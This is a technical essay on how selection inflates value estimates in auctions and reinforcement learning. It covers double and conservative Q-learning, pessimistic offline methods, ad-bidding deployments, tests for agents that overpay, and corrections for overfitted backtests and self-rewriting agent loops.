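Reinforcement learning suits decisions with later consequences. For example, a high bid in the morning can leave too little budget for the evening. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total profit from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each recorded step, it moves that estimate towards

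r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the profit just earned, s′ is the situation that followed, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later profits less weight. The true value of the best next action is unknown, so Q-learning uses the highest estimate, which tends to be too high.

Thrun and Schwartz described this problem in 1993. If n actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates are evenly spread between −ε and +ε, the update's target is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. Apart from the discount factor γ, this is the same as the correction for winning an auction with n bidders.

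Suppose an agent has bought a machine and must choose between two workshops to repair it, then two hauliers, then two marketplaces. The machine will earn $10,000 whatever the agent chooses. Each estimate is independently $1,000 too high or too low with equal probability, and there is no discounting. The higher of the two marketplace estimates averages $10,500. Q-learning uses this as the value of reaching the marketplace stage, so the estimates for both hauliers are $500 too high on average before their own errors are added. Picking the higher of those adds another $500. By the workshop stage, the top estimate averages $11,500, and with ten such stages it would average $15,000.

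Van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) keeps two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, learned from different experience. One set picks the next action and the other values it, so an update to Q₁ aims for

r + γ × Q₂(s′, the action with the highest Q₁)

The two sets swap roles at random. This is sample splitting applied at every step, and it removes the overestimate in the example.

Double Q-learning can make the estimate too low when the options differ. If one marketplace earns $10,600 and the other $10,000, ordinary Q-learning values the choice at $10,950 on average, $350 too high. In double Q-learning, the first set picks the worse marketplace a quarter of the time, so the second set's value for the pick averages $10,450, $150 less than the better marketplace earns.

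### Bids that the log rarely contains

Using two sets of estimates doesn't help if both contain the same error, which can easily happen when they come from the same log. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains why logged data make overestimation worse. Training steers the new policy towards actions with high estimates, and some of those estimates are high only because the old policy rarely took the actions. An offline agent can't correct these errors by trying the actions and seeing the poor results, as an agent that was trading would.

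In the earlier first-price auction, the agent estimates an item at $100 and its three rivals bid $12 below their own estimates. The table shows a possible log of such auctions, where a lost auction counts as zero profit.

| Bid | Auctions in the log | True average profit | Average profit in the log | Standard error | Log average minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $84 | 400 | $0.96 | $1.00 | $0.14 | $0.72 |
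| $88 | 10,000 | $1.20 | $1.20 | $0.03 | $1.14 |
| $96 | 16 | −$0.19 | $1.50 | $0.99 | −$0.48 |

An agent that trusts the averages in the log will bid $96 and lose 19 cents per auction. An average of $1.50 from 16 auctions at that bid would turn up by luck in roughly one log in 20. But an agent that can choose among dozens of rarely tried bids will probably find at least one with a misleading average.

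### Lower confidence bounds

The last column of the table gives a lower confidence bound, a figure the true average is unlikely to fall below. An agent that ranks bids by this column chooses $88. This kind of caution is called pessimism.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study agents that pick the action with the highest value of

average result + α/√n

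where n is the number of times the action appears in the log. A negative α makes the agent pessimistic and a positive one makes it optimistic. With α = 0 the agent is greedy, meaning that it takes the averages at face value. If single results have a standard deviation of about 1, the pessimistic choice is α = −√(2 log(k/δ)), where k is the number of actions and δ is the accepted chance that some bound is wrong. This is the earlier rule of subtracting c standard errors, with c set by the confidence the owner wants. With δ at 5 percent, c is about 2.9 for three actions and 3.9 for 100, because more actions give luck more chances.

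For click rates, Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2022), in *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank*, use the bound

clicks/n − √(log(1/δ)/(2n))

where n is the number of showings. Suppose users clicked one ad in its only showing and another in 500 of its 1,000 showings. With δ at 2.5 percent, the formula gives a bound below zero for the first ad and 0.46 for the second. Cief and colleagues also use a Bayesian bound, which is a low percentile of the posterior. If every click rate is equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian bounds are 0.16 and 0.47. They are tighter but depend on the prior.

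When decisions follow one another, the agent has to subtract a penalty at each step. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) analyses an update of this form:

Q(s, a) ← average reward − b(s, a) + γ × average value of the next situation

The penalty b(s, a) is larger for actions with fewer records. Penalties add up over a series of decisions. In the machine example, subtracting $1,000 from every estimate would make the first-stage figure $1,500 too low instead of $1,500 too high.

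### Conservative Q-learning

It is hard to calculate a standard error for every estimate when a neural network produces them. Conservative Q-learning, the method that Kumar and colleagues proposed, doesn't need one. It chooses the estimates that minimise

α × (average Q of the new policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions) + ½ × average squared error against the usual Q-learning targets

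The term in brackets lowers the estimates of actions the new policy favours and raises those of actions in the log. A common version replaces the first average with log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth approximation of the maximum, and so lowers whichever estimates are highest.

For a single decision with a separate estimate for each action, the solution is

Q(a) = average result of a − α × (μ(a)/β(a) − 1)

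where μ(a) is how often the new policy takes action a and β(a) is how often the log contains it. Suppose 98 percent of logged bids are $88 and 2 percent are $96, while the new policy wants to bid $96 in 80 percent of auctions. If α is $0.05, the method lowers the estimate for $96 by $1.95 and raises the one for $88 by $0.04.

This penalty depends on how rare a bid is, not directly on how uncertain its average is. A log with the same proportions and 100 times as many auctions would produce the same penalty, although its averages would be ten times as accurate. The owner should therefore use a smaller α with more data, which Kumar and colleagues' theory allows.

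If α is large enough, the method's estimate of the new policy's value is provably very unlikely to exceed the true value. Estimates for individual actions that are common in the log can still be too high. On benchmarks that included simulated control tasks, the method often scored two to five times as high as earlier methods.

The method's basic penalty also tends to make its estimates far too low, according to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested the method on two simulated movement tasks whose logs mixed expert and random behaviour, and performance fell as the random share grew. The penalty measures distance from average logged behaviour, so expert actions look unusual when most of the log is random. Similarly, a company's best bidding rule might receive a large penalty if the company had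 used it for only a few weeks.

### What pessimism guarantees

For a single choice, a short proof shows what pessimism achieves. Suppose the true value of each action lies within some margin b of its estimate, with a different margin for each action. Then

value(pick) ≥ estimate(pick) − b(pick) ≥ estimate(best) − b(best) ≥ value(best) − 2b(best)

The middle step holds because the agent picked the action with the highest lower bound. In the auction log, the margin for the best bid ($88) is about $0.06, so a pessimistic agent gives up at most $0.12 per auction, however poorly the log covers the other bids. If the log had only 16 auctions at the best bid, the margin would be well over $1 and the guarantee would be of little use.

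Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this idea to series of decisions. They find that an offline agent falls short mainly because lucky results make actions that have little to do with the best policy look good, and because records of the best policy are missing. A large enough penalty removes the first cause, but no algorithm can remove the second. For a standard class of problems, they prove that pessimism comes close to the best achievable guarantee.

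But pessimism isn't always better. Xiao and colleagues proved that greedy, optimistic and suitably pessimistic agents all have nearly the same worst-case guarantee for a single choice. They also proved that any method that does well on some problems must do far worse than an alternative on others. Pessimism does better if the log contains many trials of a good action, while optimism does better if the log covers the bad actions well and the good ones hardly at all, because the agent can then rule out the bad ones.

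In the simulations with two actions, pessimism and optimism each did better about half the time. As the number of actions grew, pessimism soon became the best choice in nearly every case. But the actions that the log covered well were random in these simulations. If a company has always bid too low, good bids are rare in its log, which favours optimism.

An owner with a reliable prior can have the agent pick the bid with the highest posterior mean instead of using pessimism. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that this does at least as well as pessimism when performance is averaged over that prior. Suppose the owner of the auction log believes that average profits at untested bids vary around zero with a standard deviation of $1. Shrinkage then cuts the $1.50 estimate for a $96 bid to about $0.76, and the agent bids $88 without any extra penalty. Pessimism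 is more useful when the owner can't supply such a prior or cares more about bad outcomes than about the average.

### Cautious bidders in live auctions

Meta used conservative Q-learning to tune the program that bids for its advertisers. Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, kept the existing bidding formula and changed only its roughly two dozen parameters. They used neural networks only during training, so the deployed formula stayed easy to explain.

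The old formula always gave the same bid in the same situation, so its log would have contained no data on other bids. Meta therefore varied each bid at random, typically by about 5 percent, on a small share of traffic for two weeks. This lowered performance on that traffic by about 0.5 percent.

Korenkevych and colleagues chose the penalty weight α in a simulator with 100 kinds of advertising campaign. With small weights, training was unstable and performance changed abruptly. With a weight of 1.0, the new policy barely differed from the old one. At 0.1, the gain stayed above 0.5 percent after 400,000 training steps. A steady gain matters because the team couldn't tell from the log alone which version of the policy was best. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that such algorithms can settle on a poor policy without visible signs.

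Meta then trained the policy on about 200,000 real campaigns and ran two week-long tests, each covering about 50 billion ad showings. The new parameters improved the main performance measure by 0.17 percent in one test (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.30) and 0.16 percent in the other (0.03 to 0.27). If the random bids had affected 10 percent of traffic, a similar gain across all traffic would have repaid their cost in about four days. The live tests compared the new parameters with the old ones, so the evidence for the penalty itself comes from the simulator. Even in the simulator, the trained model overestimated returns for some campaigns, particularly those with small budgets.

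Alibaba's AIGB-Pearl keeps its agent close to the log in a different way. *Enhancing Generative Auto-Bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (Mou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that generates a spending path for a whole campaign period and a second model that scores it. Training the planner to maximize the score risks the optimizer's curse, because the planner will find paths that the scorer overrates. On real data, the scorer ranked unseen paths with about 75 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

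The system therefore has two constraints, which keep the planner's paths similar to logged ones and stop them from changing sharply when the target result is better than any in the log. Mou and colleagues proved that together these constraints limit how far the planner's score can be from its true performance.

In live tests on the shopping site Taobao, with 6,000 advertisers over 19 days, the value of goods sold was 3.0 to 3.4 percent higher with the system than with each of four other bidding methods. In eight-day tests against versions that lacked one of the constraints, the constraint on similarity added 1.1 percent to sales and the one on sharp changes added 1.8 percent. This is more direct evidence for caution than Meta's live tests, although the paper gives no confidence intervals for these gains.

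The type of caution matters too. Mou and colleagues compared nine methods in a simulated advertising system, and conservative Q-learning came last at two of the four budget levels, behind even a method trained in a hand-built simulator.

Pinterest limits its agent's actions instead of penalising its estimates. In *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2026), an existing controller still raises or lowers bids to keep a campaign on target. Once a day, the agent adjusts how strongly the controller reacts by leaving each of two settings alone or moving it up or down by a fixed percentage, which gives nine possible actions. The agent considers only that day's results, so it doesn't take a maximum over later estimates and errors can't build up from step to step.

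Nine actions are few enough to test properly, and Pinterest reserves part of each campaign's traffic and budget for choosing among them at random. In a seven-day live test, the agent reduced the cost per click by a statistically significant 0.25 percent and left revenue about the same. For the two months after launch, Zhou and colleagues report reductions of 0.7 to 1.0 percent compared with a small share of campaign traffic that kept the old settings, but they didn't test whether those reductions were statistically significant.

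An earlier paper, *Managing Risk of Bidding in Display Advertising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), reported much larger gains. Its bidder estimated a range of plausible click rates for each ad showing and bid less when the range was wide. Profit rose by 15.4 percent in offline tests and by up to 17.5 percent in a seven-day live test on the Chinese platform YOYI. These gains were over a simple rule that bid in proportion to the predicted click rate, whereas Meta and Pinterest were improving on systems they had already tuned. An owner with a well-tuned bidder should therefore expect gains closer to Meta's and Pinterest's.

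### What low bids never reveal

Caution also has a drawback that doesn't appear in a short test. As with too much shrinkage, an agent that bids too low doesn't buy the item, so it gets no result that would correct its estimate. When it buys an item it has overestimated, the result does correct the estimate. Its remaining errors are therefore mostly underestimates, and a penalty for uncertainty makes them worse.

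Suppose a new ad is equally likely to be worth $4 or $10 per thousand showings, and the alternative is an ad known to be worth $8. The new ad is worth $7 on average, so a greedy platform never shows it, and neither does a pessimistic one. But if a thousand showings would reveal its value, the test would cost $1 on average, and half the time the platform would then earn $2 more on every later thousand. If ten thousand showings remain after the test, the expected gain from them is $10.

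Hummel and McAfee (2016), in *Machine Learning in an Auction Environment*, worked out the best bid for an ad with an uncertain click rate when the platform bids on the advertiser's behalf. Once the ad has had many showings, the best bid is roughly

expected value + C × variance of the estimate/number of showings so far

C is larger when the platform gives more weight to the future and when competing bids often fall close to the ad's value. The bonus shrinks quickly as showings increase, because the variance falls too. An ad with ten times as many showings gets about a hundredth of the bonus.

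This is compatible with the Yahoo result, in which a small penalty for noise improved the choice of ad. The Yahoo rule corrects raw estimates, which are too high among the winners, while Hummel and McAfee start from an expected value that already takes the prior into account. An agent can shrink its estimates first and then add a bonus for what it would learn.

Hummel and McAfee also found that, with realistic uncertainty, the bonus typically raised the total value of the ads shown by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. Competition in ad auctions varies so much that an uncertain ad wins some auctions even without the bonus, and the platform learns from those wins. An agent that faces strong rivals in every auction learns much less this way. Their formula is also designed for a platform that aims to show the most valuable ads over time, so it doesn't directly give the most profitable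 bid for a single buyer.

The problem can grow when an agent trains repeatedly on its own results. Yao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration*, studied bidding models that start from a narrow log produced by cautious strategies. The models improved at first when retrained on data they had generated, but then stalled well below the best achievable result. Yao and colleagues then steered training towards spending paths that looked profitable and unlike the existing data. Within three rounds, the models did better than one trained on the full dataset. These results come from an advertising benchmark, where a bad experiment costs nothing.

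The value of an experiment depends largely on how often the agent can use what it learns. Suppose a new bidding rule has a 30 percent chance of earning $0.20 more per auction than the current one and a 70 percent chance of earning $0.60 less. A trial of 400 auctions should be enough to tell which rule is better, and it costs $144 on average. If 10,000 auctions remain after the trial, the expected later gain is $600, so the trial is worth running. If only 1,000 remain, the expected gain is $60, and the agent should keep the current rule.

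Caution is better when purchases are rare and expensive, when the market changes before the agent can use what it has learned, or when the owner's log already contains a good policy. Exploration is better when the agent makes many small, similar bids and its past bids covered only a narrow range. Meta and Pinterest combined the two by exploring within fixed limits on a small share of traffic.

### Rivals and informed sellers

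A penalty for uncertain estimates doesn't correct for the winner's curse or adverse selection. In the company-purchase problem, a million past valuations would put the agent's lower confidence bound at about $75, the average value to the buyer, so an offer of $60 would still look profitable even though it loses money on average.

The penalty can happen to be about the right size. In the $100 auction, errors of up to $12 have a standard deviation of $6.93, so subtracting one standard deviation gives $93.07. That is close to $92.80, the item's average value given a win against three rivals. Against six rivals that value falls to $91, but the penalty doesn't change with the number of rivals.

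Training on the profit from each past bid, instead of on estimates of what items are worth, takes the behavior of rivals and sellers into account. The $96 bid in the log, for example, loses money on average because of which auctions it wins. But past profits are a guide to future ones only if rivals and sellers behave as before. Jin and colleagues assume that the log comes from the same environment the agent will face, which is no longer true if rivals change their bids or sellers learn the agent's habits.

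Suppose the log contains 10,000 auctions in which the agent bid $92 against three rivals and made $0.86 on average. The lower confidence bound on that average is about $0.80. If three more rivals join and bid by the same rule, the true average drops to $0.10. More records of the old auctions would only move the bound closer to $0.86.

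## Testing an agent before it trades

Invented deals can show how an agent would bid against more rivals, or better-informed sellers, than a log of past auctions contains, because the tester sets every value and so knows the right answer. The four tests below, in this order, each check for a different way of overpaying. No published standard sets pass marks for them, so the marks are judgements, chosen to fail an agent that overpays in the way being tested.

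The agent should take every test with its usual instructions, tools and reasoning limit. The tests should use new goods and numbers, because a language model may have memorized the answers to textbook problems.

### More rivals for the same item

The tester draws an item's value from a wide range, gives each bidder an estimate with a normally distributed error of $10, and lets copies of the agent bid against one another in first-price auctions. The errors should be normal because, if they were evenly spread, the right bid would not change as rivals join. The table shows what a bidder with an estimate of $100 should bid.

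| Bidders | Average value given a win | Equilibrium bid | Bid if every copy ignores what winning reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $89.71 | $84.90 | $90.28 |
| 7 | $86.48 | $83.60 | $92.60 |
| 10 | $84.61 | $82.40 | $93.50 |

The agent passes if it bids less relative to its estimate with ten bidders than with four, and if its winning bids make a profit on average at every number of bidders tested. A few hundred auctions for each number of bidders should be enough, because the tester can score losing bids as well as winning ones.

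The tester then repeats the auctions but tells each bidder that its figure is its exact private value. The right bid now rises with the number of rivals. An agent that still bids less as the number grows is reacting to the mention of rivals without working out what a win would reveal. GPT-5-mini's results showed that the private-value version can't replace the original.

### A seller who knows the value

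The tester offers the agent a used machine for $9,700 and says that such machines resell for $10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $1,000. In half the runs, the seller is a liquidator who has inspected nothing, and the purchase earns $300 on average. In the other half, the seller is an owner who knows the machine's resale value and sells only if it is below the price. Those machines resell for about $9,000 on average, so an agent that buys would lose about $700 on average.

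The agent passes if it buys from the liquidator and declines the owner's offer in at least 95 of 100 runs of each kind. An agent that refuses every offer fails. Later runs can hint at what the seller knows instead of stating it, for example by mentioning ten years of service records.

The agent should also choose its own offers in new versions of the company-purchase problem. Suppose a company is worth 40 percent more to the agent than to its owners. If its value to them lies anywhere between $0 and $80 a share, every offer loses money on average, so the agent should make none. If the range is $60 to $90, the best offer is $90, which earns an average of $15 a share. An agent that ignores what it can learn from acceptance would offer $82.50 and earn about $12.94. A reasonable passing standard is no offer in the first case and at least 90 percent of the best profit in the second.

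### More options of equal value

The tester gives the agent 10, 100 and then 1,000 machines that are all worth $10,000, with independent errors of $1,000 in the estimates. The agent picks one and forecasts its resale value. The highest raw estimate averages about $11,540 among ten machines and $13,240 among 1,000, so an agent that trusts its estimates will forecast higher prices as the list grows. The agent passes if its average forecast over a few hundred batches stays within $100 of $10,000 at every list size.

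The tester has to tell the agent that the machines barely differ, or let it work this out from the spread of the estimates. Otherwise, an agent that shrinks every estimate halfway, which is correct in the usual market, would forecast about $11,250 for the machine with the highest estimate among 100 equal ones. A second version of the test, with the usual $1,000 spread in true values, catches an agent that has merely learned to answer $10,000. In that version, the right average forecast for the machine picked from 100 is $11,773.

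If the agent is a language model that values listings itself, the tester can write 100 descriptions of one machine. The agent values them all, picks the best and forecasts its resale value. Since every description is of the same machine, if the forecast is higher than the average valuation, the difference comes from selection. The tester can measure this without knowing what the machine is worth.

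### A counterparty that adapts

The last test requires many rounds with one counterparty. A good first counterparty is the advertising seller whose free batches led a standard learning agent to pay $40,000. To pass, an agent must pay that seller no more than about $31,500, 5 percent more than the seller would make with the best fixed price. The agent must also keep at least $27,000 of the $30,000 available from an honest seller who charges $25 throughout. Without this second requirement, an agent could pass by never buying.

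Next, a program searches for the price schedule that earns the most from a copy of the agent. The tester should score the winning schedule on a fresh copy, because the search will have overestimated its earnings. For an agent that negotiates in words, the counterparty should be a person or a language model with unlimited attempts and notes on what worked before. Other opponents may still be able to exploit an agent that passes these tests.

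### What simulators provide and what they miss

Simulators can test an agent on far more deals, with budgets and changing demand. *AuctionNet* (Su, Huo and colleagues, 2024) describes one built from Alibaba's advertising data. Its released dataset covers 10 million chances to show an ad and more than 500 million auction records, with 48 bidding agents of several kinds. A tester can replace some of these agents with new ones. The rest adjust their bids during a simulated period, but their training ended beforehand, so they don't learn how a new agent bids.

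AuctionNet is a weak test for overpaying because it assumes that every agent's value estimates are accurate, and both the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse require errors in those estimates. A tester can fix this by treating the simulator's values as true and showing the agents noisy versions. A winner's curse also requires several bidders to be estimating the same value. Su and colleagues also report some biases in the generated data, although it resembles the real data overall.

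*DynamAuction* (Patard, Pla et al., 2026) simulates a buyer whose past wins change what later items are worth, as when a user tires of seeing the same ad. Bidding each ad's exact immediate value earned 2.82 per campaign. Bidding 40 percent of an estimated value earned 3.68, and planning ahead earned up to 4.33. Three standard deep reinforcement learning methods each earned less than 3 on average. One of the nine trained agents never bid, so an owner should test several training runs of the same design.

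The simulator draws the highest rival bid at random, independently of what the item is worth to the agent, so the agent learns nothing about the item from winning. Rivals also never respond to the agent, either in the simulator or in replays of recorded auctions. If the recorded rivals bid $88 for items worth $100 to the agent, the agent can bid a cent more every time and keep almost $12 per item. Real rivals who lost every auction would raise their bids or leave.

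Logs also omit some prices, which statisticians call censoring. Suppose the highest rival bid in a second-price auction is equally likely to be $80, $90, $100 or $110, and the agent has always bid $95. Its log contains only the prices it paid, which average $85. For each auction the agent lost, the log shows only that a rival bid more than $95. If each item is worth $92, a tester who relies on the logged prices would expect the agent to earn $7 an item by winning every auction. It would lose $3 an item, because the average price would be $95. DynamAuction lets the tester choose whether the agent sees the competing bid, and that setting should match the real market.

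Testers need far fewer runs if they give every agent the same auctions. Patard and colleagues ran planning and shading on the same campaigns and estimated planning's gain at 0.65, with a 95 percent margin of error of 0.13. If they had used a separate set of campaigns for each method, the margin would have been about 0.36, and they would have needed nearly eight times as many campaigns to reach the same precision.

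### The best of many backtests

A backtest runs a trading strategy on historical prices. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of returns. These scores are noisy, so an owner who backtests 100 versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest score is likely to overestimate it because of the optimizer's curse.

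Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for the number of versions tried. Their method compares the best Sharpe ratio with a bar, which is the ratio that the best of N strategies without skill would reach on average:

bar = standard deviation of the N Sharpe ratios × expected maximum of N standard normal draws

They approximate the expected maximum with a formula that gives 2.53 for 100 trials, close to the exact 2.51. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

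Φ((SR − bar) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²))

Here SR is the strategy's Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of periods, and Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. The last square root adjusts for lopsided or heavy-tailed returns and is close to 1 for most daily strategies.

In *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026), a language model proposed 100 stock-trading strategies, and the system recorded 102 trials in all. The best strategy had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over five years. The 102 ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48, and the multiplier is about 2.54, so the bar was 1.21. The strategy exceeded the bar by 0.48, or about 1.07 standard errors (0.48 × √5), which gives a deflated ratio of 0.86. That is below the usual pass mark of 0.95, which would have required a Sharpe ratio of about 1.95. If the owner had tried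 only this strategy, the bar would have been zero and the same record would have scored above 0.999.

Over the next four years, whose data the search had not used, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18. It returned 4.7 percent in total, while holding the stocks in equal amounts returned 40.8 percent.

Shorter tests make every score noisier, which raises the Sharpe ratio that the best of many worthless strategies would be expected to reach by luck. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), which had 545 trials and 139 test days, that threshold was 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues advise against trying more than 45 versions of a strategy on five years of daily data, because the best of 45 worthless versions would be expected to show a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.

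The probability of backtest overfitting is how often the candidate that performs best on one part of the data falls into the bottom half on the rest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, estimate it by splitting the history many times. With 16 blocks of time, for example, there are 12,870 ways to choose eight for picking the winner and leave eight for ranking it against the other candidates. If the winner's performance is pure luck, the probability is about one half.

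In another of Gencay's searches, the probability of overfitting was 0.80, and the chosen strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 to −0.23 on later data. In the 102-trial search, the probability was only 0.01, but the winner's profit still vanished. It kept its rank because most of the other candidates lost money. A low probability of overfitting is therefore not enough. A sensible standard is a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95, a probability of overfitting below 0.1, and a profit after costs on data that the owner uses only once.

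Neither statistic detects a strategy that uses future data. Gencay deliberately included one that used the next day's returns, and it had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a deflated ratio of 1.00. Language models can use future data without anyone intending it, because their training data may cover the test period. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini 3.5 Flash was given a false news report that had moved markets in 2013. The model sold in 28 percent of cases, often recognising the hoax. When the president's name was replaced with "the President", it sold in 96 percent. Tests should use events from after the model's training cutoff, or at least change the names.

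### Agents that improve themselves

The number of trials grows quickly when an agent rewrites its own instructions and keeps whichever version scores best. Hu and Tang, whose experiments found final scores far above real accuracy, also worked out how much a single round overstates the gain. If a round tests K rewrites on fresh items, the average overstatement for the best one is

(1 − h²) × D × κ

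D is the standard deviation of the measured gains within a round, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for four rewrites and 1.77 for 16. The calculation is the same as for the used machines. If the true gains of four rewrites have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the rewrite with the largest measured gain looks about 9.2 points better than it is, on average.

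Accepting a rewrite only if it beats the current version in a test adds to the error when most rewrites are harmful. Suppose a rewrite makes the agent worse by exactly one standard error of the test. The test will still show a gain about 16 percent of the time. In those cases, the average gain shown is about half a standard error, which overstates the true change by 1.53 standard errors. In the paper's experiments, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites after the first round were improvements.

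Hu and Tang compared several rules for accepting a rewrite:

- Greedy acceptance keeps the best rewrite if it scores higher than the current version.
- McNemar's test requires a statistically significant advantage on the items where the two versions differ.
- PACE places imaginary bets on those items and accepts the rewrite once the winnings are large enough.
- Select-then-confirm picks a rewrite on half the items and requires it to win on the other half too.
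- Bayes gates accept a rewrite if its posterior mean gain is positive.

If errors are independent, the Bayes rule accepts a rewrite only when its measured gain exceeds the average harm of a rewrite multiplied by the ratio of the error variance to the variance of true effects. In the example above, if rewrites lose 4 points on average, the gain must exceed 16 points. Such thresholds improved single decisions on fresh items, but no rule tested over whole runs did better than greedy acceptance. With 16 test items, the Bayes gate finished 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points behind, though neither difference was statistically significant. On one task, the rule based on McNemar's test missed most of the available improvement.

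One possible reason is that the loops reused the same items. A version accepted by luck has an inflated score that later rewrites must beat, so greedy acceptance automatically becomes stricter.

Separate test items were more useful than a stricter rule. Scoring the original and current versions on 64 items that the loop had never used removed the average bias in the reported gain, and took about a tenth as much evaluation as the loop. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points. Confirming a gain that small would take several hundred items. The owner of a bidding agent can likewise reserve a set of simulated auctions, and should do the same with the four tests above if developers tune the agent to pass them.

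### How researchers have tested trading agents

Most published tests of language-model traders would not meet these standards. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers, of which 75 included a trading test. Half of those tests deducted no trading costs, and the median test covered 12 months. Only 9 percent of the papers reported a result adjusted for the number of attempts. Another 23 papers gave a count of trials, but 13 of them counted repeat runs of one strategy, which measure how much its results vary rather than how many alternatives the researchers tried.

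In 51 papers, the model's training data might have overlapped the test period, and only one of them had any control for this. The papers come from one curated collection, language models coded them, and Zhang sells research tools in this field. But a script checked every supporting quotation against the papers, and a second coder agreed on costs in all 18 papers it rechecked.

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found that none earned full credit on any of four measures of coping with market stress. Seven had released code that produces trading decisions or runs backtests, but none of these programs can send an order to a broker. Some lack parts that their papers describe, including one agent's risk controls. Ratings based on the papers matched ratings based on the code in only 39 of 63 cases. An owner who adopts a published design should therefore test the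 code itself, along with whatever connects it to the market.

A backtest can easily miss the delay between an agent's seeing a price and placing an order. Wang and Saxena timed a popular design, TradingAgents, at more than four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration. A backtest that fills each order at the price when the model began reasoning uses a price that may no longer be available. The tester should fill the order at the price four minutes later and deduct the spread and fees.

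## Checking a live agent's deals

Simulated auctions can't show which rivals and sellers an agent will meet. Live trading shows its owner real outcomes, but mostly for deals that the agent, its rivals or its counterparties helped to select. To find out why the agent overpays, the owner needs a record of the agent's estimates at the time of each deal, and some deals that none of these parties helped to select.

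### What to log

The agent should write each record when it decides, before anyone knows the outcome. The record should contain:

- the value estimate and the agent's stated uncertainty
- every option it considered, with the estimates for those it rejected
- its bid or quote, the number of rivals if known, and the lowest bid that would have won
- the counterparty, and the number of earlier deals with it
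- the price, the fees and, later, the realised value and its date
- the versions of the model, instructions and settings in use

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, followed two fleets of language-model agents that traded cryptocurrencies. They matched each past trade to the instructions and settings in force when it was made, rather than the agent's current ones. Exact times matter too, because a timestamp error produced an apparent trading advantage that they had to retract.

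The list of options should contain what the agent saw. The second fleet could trade about 100 contracts, but the market summary sent to each agent listed only nine: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded. Those nine attracted 46.5 percent of new positions, compared with the 8.9 percent expected if the agents had chosen at random. The third-ranked gainer attracted 290 new positions, compared with 160 for the fourth, which wasn't listed. An auditor who assumed that these agents weighed all 100 contracts would overstate the number of options.

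The record should also mark simulated trades. Most accounts in that fleet used play money, and the software filled their orders at the live price. No counterparty chose whether to accept, so those trades can't reveal adverse selection.

Some markets give bidders information about their rivals. After a first-price auction on Google's ad exchange, bidders learn the lowest bid that would have won, whether they won or lost, according to Google's help page *Bid data sharing*. A winner can subtract this figure from its own bid to get its margin of victory.

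### Chosen deals against random deals

In the main test, the owner compares the calibration ratio for deals the agent won by its own choice with the ratio for deals assigned at random. The calibration ratio is total predicted value divided by total realised value, so a ratio above 1 means overestimation.

Suppose the agent buys the machine with the highest estimate from each batch of 100. Its estimates for these machines average $13,546 and they resell for an average of $11,773, so the ratio of estimate to resale value is 1.15. In a few batches, the owner makes the agent buy a machine at random. Those machines average $10,000 in both estimate and resale value, so their ratio is 1.00 and selection explains the whole overestimate. If the price model valued every machine $500 too high, the two ratios would be 1.19 and 1.05. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 1.14, which is the overestimate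 due to selection.

A random machine is worth $1,773 less on average than the one the agent would have picked. If one purchase in 20 is random, the test costs an average of about $89 per purchase. A cheaper test is to draw listings at random without buying them and wait for their sale prices to appear in public records.

Choosing listings by lottery removes only the agent's choice. Rivals can still outbid the agent, and sellers can still refuse. To remove their influence too, the agent would have to bid enough to win every auction in the lottery, or offer enough for every seller to accept, which is usually too expensive. An advertising exchange can do this more easily because it decides which ad to show.

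### The test at Yahoo Japan

Suzumura and Abe (2022), in *An Analysis of Selection Bias Issue for Online Advertising*, ran this comparison on Yahoo Japan's ad system. The system ranks ads by bid multiplied by estimated click rate and shows the top one, except on a small share of visits, when it shows an ad at random. The metric is the calibration ratio on top-ranked ads divided by the calibration ratio on random ads. It should equal 1 if ranking has no effect on the error.

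The live test ran for four weeks, and the results come from the last two. One random group of users saw ads ranked by a simple estimate, which divided each ad's clicks by its showings at the same position on the same site over about two weeks. The other group saw ads ranked by a model that learned from all ads together. Yahoo Japan keeps the model's details confidential, but Suzumura and Abe say such a model can use information like the user's age and gender, the ad's size and category, and the ad's own click history.

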